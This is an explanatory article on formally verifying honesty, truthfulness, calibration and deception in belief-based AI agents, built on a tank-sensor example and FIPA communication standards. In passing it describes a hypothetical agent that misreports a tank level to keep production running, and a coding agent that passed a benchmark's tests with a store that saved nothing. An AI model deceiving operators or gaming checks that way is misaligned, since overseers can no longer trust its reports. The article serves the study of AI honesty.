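# Formally checking honesty, truthfulness and other properties of AI agents with explicit beliefs

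## What do honesty, truthfulness and explicit belief mean, and what is a formal proof about an agent?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and decides for itself what to do. Some agents keep a record of what they take to be true, as sentences or as probabilities attached to sentences, and consult it whenever they choose an action. The items in that record are the agent's explicit beliefs, and the whole record is its belief base. Anyone who can read the belief base can compare it with what the agent reports, so it makes sense to ask for a mathematical proof that the agent never asserts what it disbelieves. Computer scientists call this kind of proof formal verification, and have applied it to agents since the late 1990s, mostly to show that the agents' decisions are safe.

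The standard design for such a program is the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its environment, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Programming languages such as Jason, GOAL and Gwendolen let a programmer write these parts directly.

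An inspection agent in a factory might read a level sensor, update its belief base and send a message about whether a storage tank is full. A "full" message stops the inflow and therefore production. The sensor may be wrong. The agent may believe that the tank is full, believe that it is not full, or have no belief, for instance because no reading has arrived yet. Suppose the agent's program has two versions. The honest version sends whatever its belief base contains about the tank, and sends nothing if the base contains nothing about it. The faulty version does the same, except that it sends "not full" when its belief base contains "full", which keeps production running.

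### Honest, truthful and undeluded

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards that AI statements should meet, and it distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse in everyday talk about lying. In the table, S stands for any sentence, and the arrow means "if … then".

| Property | In words | In logic, for every S | How the tank agent could break it |
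|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | It states only what is true | states(S) → true(S) | It sends "full" while the tank is half empty |
| Undeluded | It believes only what is true | believes(S) → true(S) | Its belief base contains "full" while the tank is half empty |
| Honest | It states only what it believes | states(S) → believes(S) | It sends "not full" while its belief base contains "full" |

An agent that is honest and undeluded is also truthful. If it states a sentence S, then it believes S because it is honest, and S is therefore true because the agent is undeluded. So everything it states is true, which is the definition of truthful.

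Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. If the sensor sticks at "full" when the tank is half empty, the honest version of the program believes "full" and sends "full", so its message is honest but false. An agent can also be truthful without being honest, but only by coincidence. If the tank stays half empty and the sensor stays stuck for a week, the faulty version believes "full" but sends "not full" every time, so all its messages that week are true even though they contradict its beliefs.

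Evans and colleagues write that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed" to be honest. This leaves room for an agent that is truthful but dishonest, because their claim is about systems that talk about a wide variety of topics. Such a system could be dishonest and still truthful only if a great many statements it disbelieved happened to be true. An agent with only one sentence to say can be lucky in this way for a long time, so a proof has to cover that case too.

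An "if … then" statement fails only when its first part holds and its second part does not, so an agent that never states anything is automatically truthful and honest. It can still be deluded, for example if a stuck sensor gives it a false belief. If it has no beliefs either, it meets all three definitions trivially, as Evans and colleagues note. They recommend aiming for usefulness as well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to train a system to report what it knows, includes some of that usefulness in its definition of honesty by requiring an honest agent to report its beliefs accurately when asked. A tank agent that believes "full" but stays silent when questioned is honest under the 2021 definition but not under this one.

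Truthfulness in this sense is also narrow because it ignores why an agent made a statement and how a listener reacts to it, so a true remark chosen to mislead still counts as truthful. Evans and colleagues accept this because the broader notion is too vague to write a standard around, and it is certainly too vague for a proof. They loosen the definition by calling a system truthful if it only rarely states falsehoods, but a proof in the sense used here needs the strict version, in which a single false statement refutes the claim.

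### Explicit and implicit belief

Whether an agent is honest depends on how its statements compare with its beliefs, so it matters which beliefs count. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds to be true, from implicit beliefs, which follow from them. Lorini (2018), in *In Praise of Belief Bases*, defines both in terms of a belief base that a programmer can inspect. An explicit belief is an item in the base, and an implicit belief is anything one can deduce from the base together with background facts that all the agents involved take for granted.

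In his example, two agents each have the sentence *p* in their belief base, and both take for granted that *p* implies *q*. Neither base contains *q*, but both agents believe it implicitly because it is true in every situation compatible with what they hold. Suppose *p* is "the tank is full", *q* is "there is no room for the next delivery", and one of the agents announces *q*. The agent is honest if implicit beliefs count, but dishonest if only explicit beliefs count, because it has then stated something it does not believe.

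Either reading is acceptable, but the specification has to pick one. The explicit reading is easy to check, because the verifier only has to look the sentence up, but an agent fails the check if it announces a correct conclusion before storing it. The implicit reading allows this, but it counts conclusions the agent may never have drawn as beliefs. Real programs need time to make inferences, and no belief base contains every consequence of its contents, since there are infinitely many. For an agent whose only subject is whether one tank is full, the two readings agree.

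### The belief mapping

Someone has to specify which values in a computer's memory count as believing which sentence. This rule is called the belief mapping. Without it, the word "believes" in the definition of honesty doesn't refer to anything in the machine, so there is no claim about the machine to verify.

Alechina and Logan give the clearest account in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*. They treat an agent's state as a finite set of memory locations, each with one of finitely many values, and map these values to beliefs. For example, one location might contain a temperature sensor's output, an integer between −50 and 50. If it contains 20, the mapping ascribes to the agent the belief that the outside temperature is 20 °C. A coarser mapping could send every value above 20 to the belief that it is warm. If the sensor fails and the location is empty,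 the agent may have no belief about the temperature.

The translation is fixed and does not depend on the actual weather. If it did, it could make false beliefs impossible by definition, and every agent would then be undeluded. Alechina and Logan also allow contradictory beliefs, so an agent with temperature sensors in two locations may believe a sentence and its negation at once. By the definition of honesty, such an agent could honestly assert either one, but it could not be undeluded.

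They offer this as a replacement for the older approach, in which an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. That approach is mathematically attractive, but it implies that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, and it gives no general method for working out from a real program which situations the agent cannot rule out. In its most concrete version, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every state of the whole system in which the agent's memory is the same as it is now. If a tank's sensor never errs, for example, it reads "full" only when the tank is full, so the agent "knows" that the tank is full as soon as the reading arrives, even if its program throws the reading away.

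Even a fixed mapping can identify the wrong thing as the agent's belief. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting agent that learns that the wind gauge it uses has jammed and now always shows "no wind". A capable agent stops trusting the gauge and answers from the other measurements, or from how windy it usually is. A verifier who had mapped the gauge reading to the agent's belief would call that answer dishonest, although the error is in the mapping. For the tank agent, the mapping should likewise use the belief base rather than the sensor input.

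Identifying the beliefs in a BDI program mostly takes care, because the programmer decided where they go. Language models are not designed with a place for beliefs, and there is no agreed way to map beliefs onto them. *Truthful AI* requires that ascribed beliefs predict the system's behaviour and also correspond naturally to the computations behind it, while *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) requires only prediction and treats inner structure as a rival requirement.

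### Model, specification, proof

A formal proof about an agent starts from a model and a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system that lists the states it can be in and which states can follow each one. The specification is the property to be checked, written in logic precise enough for a machine to evaluate. Verifying the agent means showing that the model satisfies the specification in every case the model allows. If it does not, at least one possible run of the model violates the property, and that run is a counterexample. Engineers often find a counterexample more useful than a proof because it shows step by step how the failure happens.

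In the model of the tank agent, the tank is full or not, the sensor is right or wrong, and the belief and the message are each "full", "not full" or none. That gives at most 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 states. Honesty holds in 20 of them: the 12 in which the agent sends nothing, and the 8 in which its message matches its belief. The other 16 are dishonest. The agent is honest exactly when its program can never reach any of those 16, which is true of only one of the two versions of the reporting rule.

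Honesty depends only on the belief and the message, so the verifier can check it without considering the tank. Truthfulness also depends on the tank's actual state, so checking it requires some assumption about the sensor. Dennis and colleagues' method similarly separates the agent's beliefs from the physical world. Proving that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of that world, so they instead prove that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They write this as □B¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". They say their guarantees concern the system's decisions, not its external effects.

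That formula also shows how exact a specification has to be. Read literally, it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, but the paper describes it as the agent never believing that something bad happens. An agent with no belief either way, such as the tank agent before its first reading, satisfies the paper's description but violates the formula.

The two main ways to get the proof are model checking and theorem proving. Model checking automatically searches every state the model can reach. Dennis and colleagues work out which perceptions could reach the agent and let the checker try all combinations of them, so the result holds whatever information arrives. For Java programs, Java Pathfinder can search the execution paths of the actual program, so there is no separate model that might differ from the code, though this is typically much slower. Theorem proving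 derives the property from a logical description of the system, usually with software that checks each step. It does not need to visit states one by one, so it can handle infinitely many. If the tank agent stored the exact level as a real number, no search could list all its possible beliefs, but the proof for the honest version would still be short, because the program sends a sentence only after finding it in the belief base.

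### What a proof covers and what it assumes

Testing means running the agent on some inputs and observing what it does. A thousand test runs of the faulty tank agent would miss the fault if the sensor never read "full" during them, because the program misreports only in that case. A model checker would try that reading too. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on software that acts as a medical device, says that testing samples the possible inputs, while a proof covers everything the specification allows. It adds that the proof holds only for properties someone wrote down, under assumptions someone recorded, and only to the extent that any model matches the code.

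*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names the gaps that a sound proof closes and leaves open. It closes the evaluation gap, meaning that the check misses no violation inside the model. It leaves open the requirement gap, between the written specification and what people wanted, and the model gap, between the model and the world. In one of the paper's cases, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent made the store six times faster, and its version still passed all the correctness tests, but it no longer saved anything. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's code simply recalculated each one when asked for it. This would not work with real values, which are not predictable, but no written requirement said that the store had to save data.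 The mute tank agent is another example of a requirement gap, because a specification that requires only honesty does not require the agent to report anything.

A machine-checked proof can miss bugs if its model of the machine is incomplete or unrealistic. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates code into machine instructions while a program runs. Two bugs that testing had missed also went undetected by the proof for a while, because the first version of the model left out the processor's instruction cache and assumed that all memory lies below a certain address. The AI agent that did the programming had made the same optimistic assumptions. The developers found the bugs by asking an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions.

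It is good practice to publish a proof's assumptions alongside it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* does this for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies. A list for the tank agent would have to include the assumptions that the belief mapping points at the right memory, that this memory keeps its contents, and that the control-room screen shows the message the program sent.

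## Which properties of an agent's beliefs can be written as checkable statements?

The checker needs the tank agent's messages to check either property, along with its belief base for honesty or the state of the tank for truthfulness. We can also sort other desirable properties by what the checker has to read. In the table, P(S) is the probability the agent assigns to S. The last column gives the smallest piece of evidence that could show an agent lacks the property, which largely determines how to prove that an agent has it.

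| Property | Formula, for every S | What the checker reads | Example violation | Smallest refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No contradiction follows from the belief base | Belief base | The base contains "full" and "not full" | One state |
| Coherence | A single probability distribution yields every stored P(S) | Belief base | P(full) = 0.7 and P(not full) = 0.5 | One state |
| Rational revision | After learning S, believes(S) (one of eight postulates) | Belief base before and after an update, and the new information | The sensor reports "not full" and the base still contains only "full" | One step; two runs for some postulates |
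| Recorded source | believes(S) → the base names a source for S | Belief base | The base contains "full" with no reading attached | One state |
| Honesty | states(S) → believes(S) | Belief base, messages | The agent sends "not full" while its base contains only "full" | One state |
| Matching confidence | states(S with probability x) → P(S) = x | Belief base, messages | The agent reports 95% while P(full) = 0.6 | One state |
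| Disclosure | asked(S) and believes(S) → eventually states(S) | Belief base, questions, messages | The agent believes "full" and never answers the question | One whole run |
| Fitting action | does(A) → believes(what A presupposes) | Belief base, actions | The agent opens the inlet while its base contains only "full" | One state |
| Undeluded | believes(S) → true(S) | Belief base, world | The base contains "full" while the tank is half empty | One state |
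| Calibration | Where P(S) = x, S is true in a share x of cases | Belief base, world | The tank is full in 60 of 100 cases with P(full) = 0.9 | Many cases |
| Truthfulness | states(S) → true(S) | Messages, world | The agent sends "full" while the tank is half empty | One state |
| No lying | Never: states(S), believes(not S) and intends(hearer believes S) | Belief base, intentions, messages | The agent sends "not full", believing "full", so that the operator will believe it | One state |
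| No deception | Never: the agent misleads the hearer into believing S | All of the above and the hearer's beliefs | The operator believes the false message and keeps the inflow running | Two or more runs |

### The belief base alone

A checker that only looks for a sentence and its negation will miss some inconsistent belief bases. Suppose the base contains "the tank is full", "if the tank is full, the alarm is on" and "the alarm is off". No two of these contradict each other, but all three cannot be true together. To detect this, the checker has to search for a situation in which every sentence in the base is true. In the worst case, every known method for doing this takes time that grows exponentially with the number of basic facts.

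Many logics of belief avoid the search for contradictions by assuming that beliefs are consistent. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines lying and related forms of dishonesty in a logic with an axiom that no agent believes a contradiction. It uses this axiom to prove that a statement can't be both sincere and a lie. Alechina and Logan's agents may hold contradictory beliefs, and for them the same message can be both, so it is worth proving consistency first.

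If an agent's beliefs are probabilities, we can check whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose the agent gives 0.6 to "the tank is full", 0.7 to "the valve is stuck" and 0.2 to both being true. Each number is possible by itself, but together they imply a probability of 0.4 that only the tank is full and 0.5 that only the valve is stuck. Adding the 0.2 for both gives 1.1, so "neither" would need a probability of −0.1.

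The standard argument against holding such numbers is that they allow a sure loss, known as a Dutch book. Suppose each probability is the price in euros at which the agent would buy or sell a ticket that pays €1 if the sentence is true. The agent buys the "full" and "stuck" tickets for €1.30 in total and sells the "both" ticket for €0.20, so it has spent a net €1.10. If both sentences are true, it collects €2 and pays out €1. If only one is true, it collects €1, and if neither is, it collects nothing. It therefore loses at least €0.10 in every case. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that any set of probabilities that no distribution can produce allows such a loss.

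The tank agent doesn't gamble, but a checker can still use the argument to reject its probabilities as incoherent without knowing anything about the tank. Because the check doesn't use the tank's actual state, we learn little about the tank from coherence. Probabilities of 0.99 for "full" and 0.01 for "not full" are coherent even when the tank is empty.

Beliefs also have to change when new information arrives. The usual standard for these changes is the eight AGM postulates, which grew out of 1985 work by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The success postulate requires the agent to believe S after learning S. If the base contains "full" and the sensor reports "not full", the new base must contain "not full". Another postulate, called vacuity or preservation, requires the agent to keep all its old beliefs if the new information is consistent with them. If the base contains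 only "a delivery is due at noon" and the sensor reports "full", the new base must still contain the belief about the delivery. A program that keeps only the latest reading satisfies success but violates preservation.

The eight postulates are weaker than they look when a reading contradicts an agent's beliefs. The agent can satisfy all of them even if it then forgets everything else it believed, including its beliefs about deliveries.

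Success is also open to dispute, because it requires an agent to accept any new information. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) models three kinds of hearer who receive a statement that contradicts their beliefs. The first adds it anyway and becomes inconsistent, like the characters in *The Invention of Lying* who believe a man with two visible arms when he says he has one. The second rejects it, which violates success. The third gives up enough old beliefs to accept the new one, as the AGM postulates require. If a tank sensor occasionally glitches, an engineer might well prefer an agent that sometimes rejects its readings.

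The AGM postulates concern everything that follows from an agent's beliefs, so applying them to a belief base, the set of items the agent stores, takes some care. Suppose one agent stores "full" and "valve shut" as two items, and another stores the single item "full and valve shut". Their implicit beliefs are the same. If both then learn "not full" and simply delete any stored item that conflicts with it, the first agent keeps "valve shut" and the second loses it, although under AGM they should end up with the same beliefs.

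A rule that every belief must have a recorded source is easier to check. The agent language Jason supports it directly by annotating beliefs as coming from perception, the agent itself or another named agent. A checker can use the belief base to check that an annotation exists, but to check that it is correct, it also needs a log of the readings and messages that arrived.

### Beliefs against messages and actions

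An honest agent states only what it believes, which is a stronger requirement than never stating what it disbelieves. Van Ditmarsch calls a speaker truthful (his word for honest) if she believes the sentence she announces, lying if she believes its negation, and bluffing if she believes neither. Sakama and colleagues call the last case bullshit, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In their example, a financial consultant paid by the hour recommends buying stocks without any view on whether it is a good idea. Similarly, a tank agent might send "full" before its first reading, when it has no belief about whether the tank is full. A specification that forbids only disbelieved statements would allow that message.

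If the agent stores probabilities, the natural counterpart of honesty is that its stated confidence matches its stored confidence within a tolerance, say 0.01 either way. The tolerance is needed because an agent that stores 0.874 and reports "87%" has only rounded. If the agent uses words like "probably", the specification also needs an agreed range of probabilities for each word.

An agent can pass both checks and still mislead. Sakama and colleagues give the example of John, who wants to marry Mary and tells her, correctly, that he has a permanent job. He believes the company is almost bankrupt and his income won't be stable, but he doesn't mention this and expects her to conclude the opposite. They call this a half-truth. By their definition every half-truth is a sincere statement, so only a disclosure rule would detect this one.

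It is hard to specify which beliefs John should disclose. Requiring him to disclose all of them would be absurd. A verifier could list the topics in advance, or require answers only to direct questions, as Friedl and colleagues do in their definition of honesty. Requiring John to correct any false conclusion he expects Mary to draw comes closest to what people want, but then the specification has to include John's beliefs about how Mary reasons.

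An agent's actions can also conflict with its beliefs. This is simple to check when the beliefs are stored as sentences. If opening the inlet presupposes that the tank is not full, the agent may open it only if its belief base contains "not full". When the beliefs are probabilities, the checker also needs to know the cost of each mistake. Suppose an overflow costs €100 and stopping the inflow needlessly costs €20. With P(full) = 0.3, letting the inflow run has an expected cost of €30 and stopping it has an expected cost of 0.7 × €20 = €14, so stopping fits the agent's beliefs. Letting it run would fit them only if P(full) were below one sixth. If a needless stop cost €50 instead, letting the inflow run would be the right choice at 0.3, so a checker that doesn't know the costs cannot tell whether the action fits the belief.

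### Beliefs and messages against the world

Calibration is the counterpart of being undeluded for an agent that stores probabilities. An agent is calibrated if 90% of the sentences to which it assigns probability 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other probability.

Suppose the sensor reports "full" in 95% of the cases in which the tank is full and in 10% of the cases in which it isn't, and the tank is full half the time. Out of 1,000 occasions, the tank is full on 500, and the sensor reports "full" on 475 of those and on 50 of the other 500. So when the sensor reports "full", the tank is full in 475 cases out of 525, or about 90%, and an agent that stores 0.9 after such a reading is about right. In a factory where the tank is full only a tenth of the time, the figure drops to 95 cases out of 185, or 51%, so the same agent would be badly overconfident. A proof of calibration therefore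 holds only for particular surroundings.

An agent can also be calibrated without being useful. In the first factory, an agent that ignores its sensor and always stores 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

### Lying and deception

The definition of lying that most philosophers accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four parts. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. Sakama and colleagues write this as

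C_ab S ∧ B_a ¬S ∧ I_a B_b S

where *a* communicates S to *b*, *a* believes that S is false, and *a* intends that *b* believe S. The hearer's actual beliefs do not appear in the formula, and a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The checker has to read only the speaker's mind, but it has to read intentions as well as beliefs.

BDI agents store intentions, but not necessarily the one the formula requires. For example, the faulty tank agent sends "not full" to keep production running. If its program contains no goal about what the operator should believe, the formula does not count the message as a lie. Van Ditmarsch leaves intention out of the definition, which is usually better for verification. A consistent agent that states only what it believes never states what it believes to be false, so proving that it is honest rules out every lie, with no need to find an intention in its program.

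Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared the formulas in the literature with the conditions philosophers set. Among the modal-logic formulas for lying, he found only one that met them all, by Sakama and co-authors, and he found none for deception. He also objects that programmers don't use these logics to build agents, and describes an alternative by Sakama that works directly on the belief base. When honest reasoning from its base would not serve its purpose, the agent reasons from an altered copy, with some beliefs removed and some disinformation added. If the real base refutes anything added, the agent is lying. If the agent has added something but the base refutes none of it, the agent is bullshitting, and if it has only removed beliefs, it is withholding information. The faulty tank agent's altered copy lacks "full"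 and contains "not full", so the agent is lying under this definition. A checker could read the belief base and what was removed or added, but the intention to deceive is only assumed to be the agent's reason for altering the copy.

Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed. Sakama and colleagues define deception by lying as a lie that makes the hearer believe S. An agent can also deceive by staying silent, and *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) formalises deception by omission alongside deception by commission. If the control room takes silence to mean "not full", even the mute tank agent can deceive, so a careful specification would count its silence as a message.

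*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) instead defines deception by what agents would do. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and turns it into a program. The definition uses a causal game, a diagram of the chance events, decisions and payoffs in a situation and how each affects the others. An agent believes S if it acts as though it had observed that S is true and would have acted differently had it observed that S is false. It intends an outcome if, roughly, it would have been content to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not have lit the fire if the money had been guaranteed,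 so he intended to get it. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

A speaker then deceives a hearer about S if the speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision, the hearer falsely believes S, and the speaker does not believe S. In Sahbane and colleagues' example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice but not the strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. Its best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak. A weak signaller that defends gets 2 points because the opponent does not attack, but it gets only 1 if it retreats and the opponent attacks.

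So a weak signaller that defends deceives the opponent. The opponent falsely believes "strong", because it acts as it would if it had seen a strong signaller and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The signaller intends to prevent the attack, because it would rather retreat and collect 3 points if the opponent were certain not to attack. The signaller does not believe "strong", because it would defend whatever it observed. For the same reason, it does not believe "weak" either, even though it has observed its own type. An agent with a belief base would have "weak" stored there.

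The logical and causal-game definitions of deception give different results when a lie happens to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, guards interrogate the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta about his comrade Gris. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins but says that he is hiding in the cemetery. The guards believe him, and Gris turns out to be in the cemetery. Let S be "Gris is in the cemetery". Ibbieta states S, believes S is false, intends the guards to believe S, and causes them to believe it by lying, so every part of the logical formula for deception holds. The causal-game definition also requires the guards' belief to be false, and their belief is true, so under that definition Ibbieta has not deceived them about S.

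According to the encyclopedia, Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, which favours the causal-game definition. Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, but their formula does not require the belief to be false. This affects what a verifier has to check. Suppose the tank agent's sensor is stuck at "full" when the tank is half empty, and the agent sends "not full" to fool an operator, who believes it. This is deception under the logical formula, and a verifier can establish that without checking the tank's actual level. It is not deception under the causal-game definition, because the operator's belief is true, and the verifier has to check the level to find that out.

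### How a property fails decides how to prove it

For most of the properties in the table, a single state is enough to show a violation, so a model checker only has to evaluate the formula in each state it reaches. A theorem prover can show that the formula holds at the start and that no step of the program can make it false. The success postulate is about the step from the old belief base to the new one, but it also becomes a single-state property if the model stores the latest input.

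Disclosure is harder to check because it only requires the agent to answer eventually. No finite period of silence shows a violation as long as the agent might still answer. In a finite model, the counterexample is a loop in which the question stays unanswered forever, and model checkers can search for such loops. A deadline makes checking easier. If the agent has to reply within five steps, for example, adding a counter to the state is enough.

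Some useful properties require that something can happen. *On Verifying Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) checks what an agent knows after a series of observations. In its example, a traveller wants to know whether she has entered France, where a red traffic light can change straight to green. Across the border, amber always comes in between. One formula states that she cannot tell from green lights alone, however many she sees, and a single revealing series of greens would refute it. Another states that some series of observations tells her she is in France. To refute that one, the checker has to rule out every possible series. The paper proves that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so a modest amount of memory is enough to solve it, but all known methods can take exponential time. For the tank agent, requiring that some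 series of readings leads it to send "full" would exclude the mute version.

Other properties can be checked only by comparing two runs. For example, showing that two agents with the same implicit beliefs revise them differently requires a run of each. The causal-game definitions of belief and intention also depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances, as does any test of whether the stored belief affects the message at all. A standard method is to run two copies of the system side by side in one model, so that the comparison becomes a property of a single larger state. This squares the number of possible states, so the tank agent's 36 become up to 1,296. Sahbane and colleagues' checker instead goes through every possible setting of the game and determines whether the agent deceives in each by comparing its policy with a reference policy known to be safe. They used the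 checker during training to reject deceptive policies, and in two small games the agents learned the best honest policy. They warn that going through every setting might become intractable for larger games.

Calibration is the one statistical property in the table. An agent that stores 0.9 should be wrong one time in ten, so no single mistake counts against it. If it stores 0.9 for "the tank is full" in 100 independent cases and the tank is full in only 60, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a calibrated agent would be right in about 90, with a standard deviation of 3. Such a test gives strong evidence but not a proof. For a proof, the verifier has to include the probabilities in the model, such as the sensor's 95% and 10% and how often the tank is full, and have a probabilistic model checker compute exactly how often the tank is full when the agent stores 0.9.

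## Can an outside observer verify that an agent believes what it says?

A verifier can check the tank agent for honesty because it can inspect the agent's belief base. In the 1990s, computer scientists wanted agents from different companies to trade and negotiate, but no company could expect to look inside another's agents. They designed agent communication languages, which are standard sets of message types with agreed meanings. The best known were KQML, from a US defence research programme, and the language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities. Both defined messages partly by what the sender believes, which started a dispute about whether anyone could check that a sender complied with these definitions.

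### The sincerity condition

The basic message type is *inform*, which agent *i* uses to tell agent *j* that S is true. FIPA (2000) defined it by a precondition on the sender and an intended effect on the receiver:

Precondition: B_i S ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j S ∨ Uif_j S)

Intended effect: B_j S

B_i S means that *i* believes S. Bif_j S means that *j* believes either S or its negation, and Uif_j S means that *j* is uncertain but considers one of the two more likely. The first part of the precondition, B_i S, is the sincerity condition, which applies the requirement of honesty to one type of message.

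The second part forbids the sender from informing a receiver about S if the sender believes the receiver already has a view on S. FIPA's reason is that an agent can't rationally try to bring about something it knows has already happened. This makes the precondition stricter than honesty. The tank agent is honest but breaks the standard if it repeats "full" every minute to a control room that it believes accepted the first message.

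FIPA also considered messages that one agent passes on for another. If a sensor agent asks the tank agent to inform the control room that the tank is full, the tank agent must believe that the tank is full before sending the message. FIPA mentions a weaker kind of forwarding in which the tank agent reports only that the sensor agent wants the control room to be informed. The tank agent can send that message honestly even if it doesn't know whether the tank is full.

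According to FIPA, whether the receiver believes S depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability, which are roughly the properties of being honest and undeluded. The receiver is entitled to conclude that the sender believes S, but this conclusion is safe only if senders meet the sincerity condition. FIPA required every agent that uses *inform* to meet it, but admitted in 1999 that demonstrating an agent's compliance was "not a problem which has been solved", as Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues point out in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (2006).

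### Sincerity as a specification

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) states the problem precisely. Its formal framework contains the agents' programs, the programs' possible states, a language for messages, a language for the conditions attached to messages, and interpretations that give both languages their meaning. The framework is verifiable if an independent observer can decide, from a program's text, whether the program meets the condition attached to each message it sends. Checking sincerity is then ordinary program verification, with the sincerity condition as the specification.

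The condition in FIPA's language uses the symbol B_i, but the standard provides no belief mapping to give the symbol a meaning. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) writes that nobody could verify whether a program complied, because nobody knew how to attribute FIPA-style mental states to programs.

Even with a belief mapping, the logic can be too expressive to check. One summary of Wooldridge's 1998 paper reports that compliance with FIPA's language is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. This is plausible because FIPA's logic includes "for all" and "there exists". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of sentences in such a logic, whether one follows from the other. If an agent's belief base contains general rules about valves and deliveries, deciding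 whether the agent implicitly believes its own announcement can require deciding whether the announcement follows from those rules.

Programs with unlimited memory cause a similar difficulty whichever logic is used. Deciding whether such a program ever reaches the line that sends a dishonest message is as hard as deciding whether a program ever halts, which Turing also proved undecidable.

An undecidable problem can still have many solvable cases, so a verifier may find a proof for a particular agent. But a standards body that wants to certify whatever agents vendors submit has no method that is sure to finish for every agent.

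The same summary reports that verification is co-NP-complete for two simpler frameworks based on propositional logic. Propositional logic has no "for all", only basic facts joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". An algorithm can always decide the question in these frameworks. When the answer is no, anyone can quickly check a short piece of evidence for it, such as a situation in which everything in the belief base is true and the message is false. To confirm a yes, the verifier has to rule out every such situation, which is as hard as checking a belief base for hidden contradictions. With 30 basic facts, there are about a billion situations to consider, though software for these problems is often much faster than the worst case.

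Whether this counts as verifiable depends on the definition. The summary defines verifiability in one place as decidability and in another as decidability in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under the stricter definition, a co-NP-complete framework is not verifiable unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Counting only explicit beliefs avoids some of the computation, but the verifier still has to check every state the program can reach.

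### An eight-line program

In the 1999 paper, Wooldridge showed that a checkable version was possible by replacing belief with knowledge. He used the older approach that Alechina and Logan wanted to replace, in which an agent knows whatever its current state guarantees to be true. This is a definition about program states, so it supplies the mapping that FIPA's standard lacks. The sincerity condition becomes

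does_i(inform(j, S)) → K_i S

where K_i S means that *i* knows S. His language applies the same idea to questions and promises. An agent may ask whether S is true only if it doesn't know the answer, and may commit to an action only if it knows that it will not let the deadline pass without performing it.

He illustrates this with a small program, which in simplified notation runs as follows:

```
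0: x := 5
1: if x = 5, go to 3
2: inform(x ≠ 5)
3: refrain from inform(x > 6) until x = 7
4: if x > 6, go to 7
5: x := x + 1
6: go to 4
7: inform(x > 6)
```

Line 0 sets x to 5, which makes the message in line 2 false, but line 1 skips line 2 whenever x is 5, so the agent could send the message only if it were true. In line 3 the agent promises not to send "x > 6" until x is 7. It then raises x from 5 to 7 in steps of 1, leaves the loop, and sends "x > 6" in line 7, when the statement is true and the promise allows it.

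Wooldridge's method is theorem proving, with no automatic search. He translates the program into logical formulas that describe all its runs, then derives the conditions on each message from these formulas and the rule that an agent knows the values of its own variables. He only sketches the proof, which he calls straightforward but somewhat lengthy.

Requiring an agent to know what it says is stricter than requiring honesty, because an agent can only know what is true. This causes no problem in the example, where every *inform* message is about the sender's own memory. But the honest tank agent would fail the requirement if its sensor could ever be wrong, because in some run it would believe the tank was full and send "full" when the tank was half empty.

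### Model checking with MABLE

Huget and Wooldridge (2004) applied model checking to the problem, and Wooldridge and colleagues gave a longer account in 2006. They used MABLE, a programming language that resembles C but gives each agent explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. MABLE stores these as sets of facts, and an agent believes a sentence if it is in the agent's belief set, so the belief mapping is part of the language. A compiler translates the program and the property being checked into input for Spin, an existing model checker.

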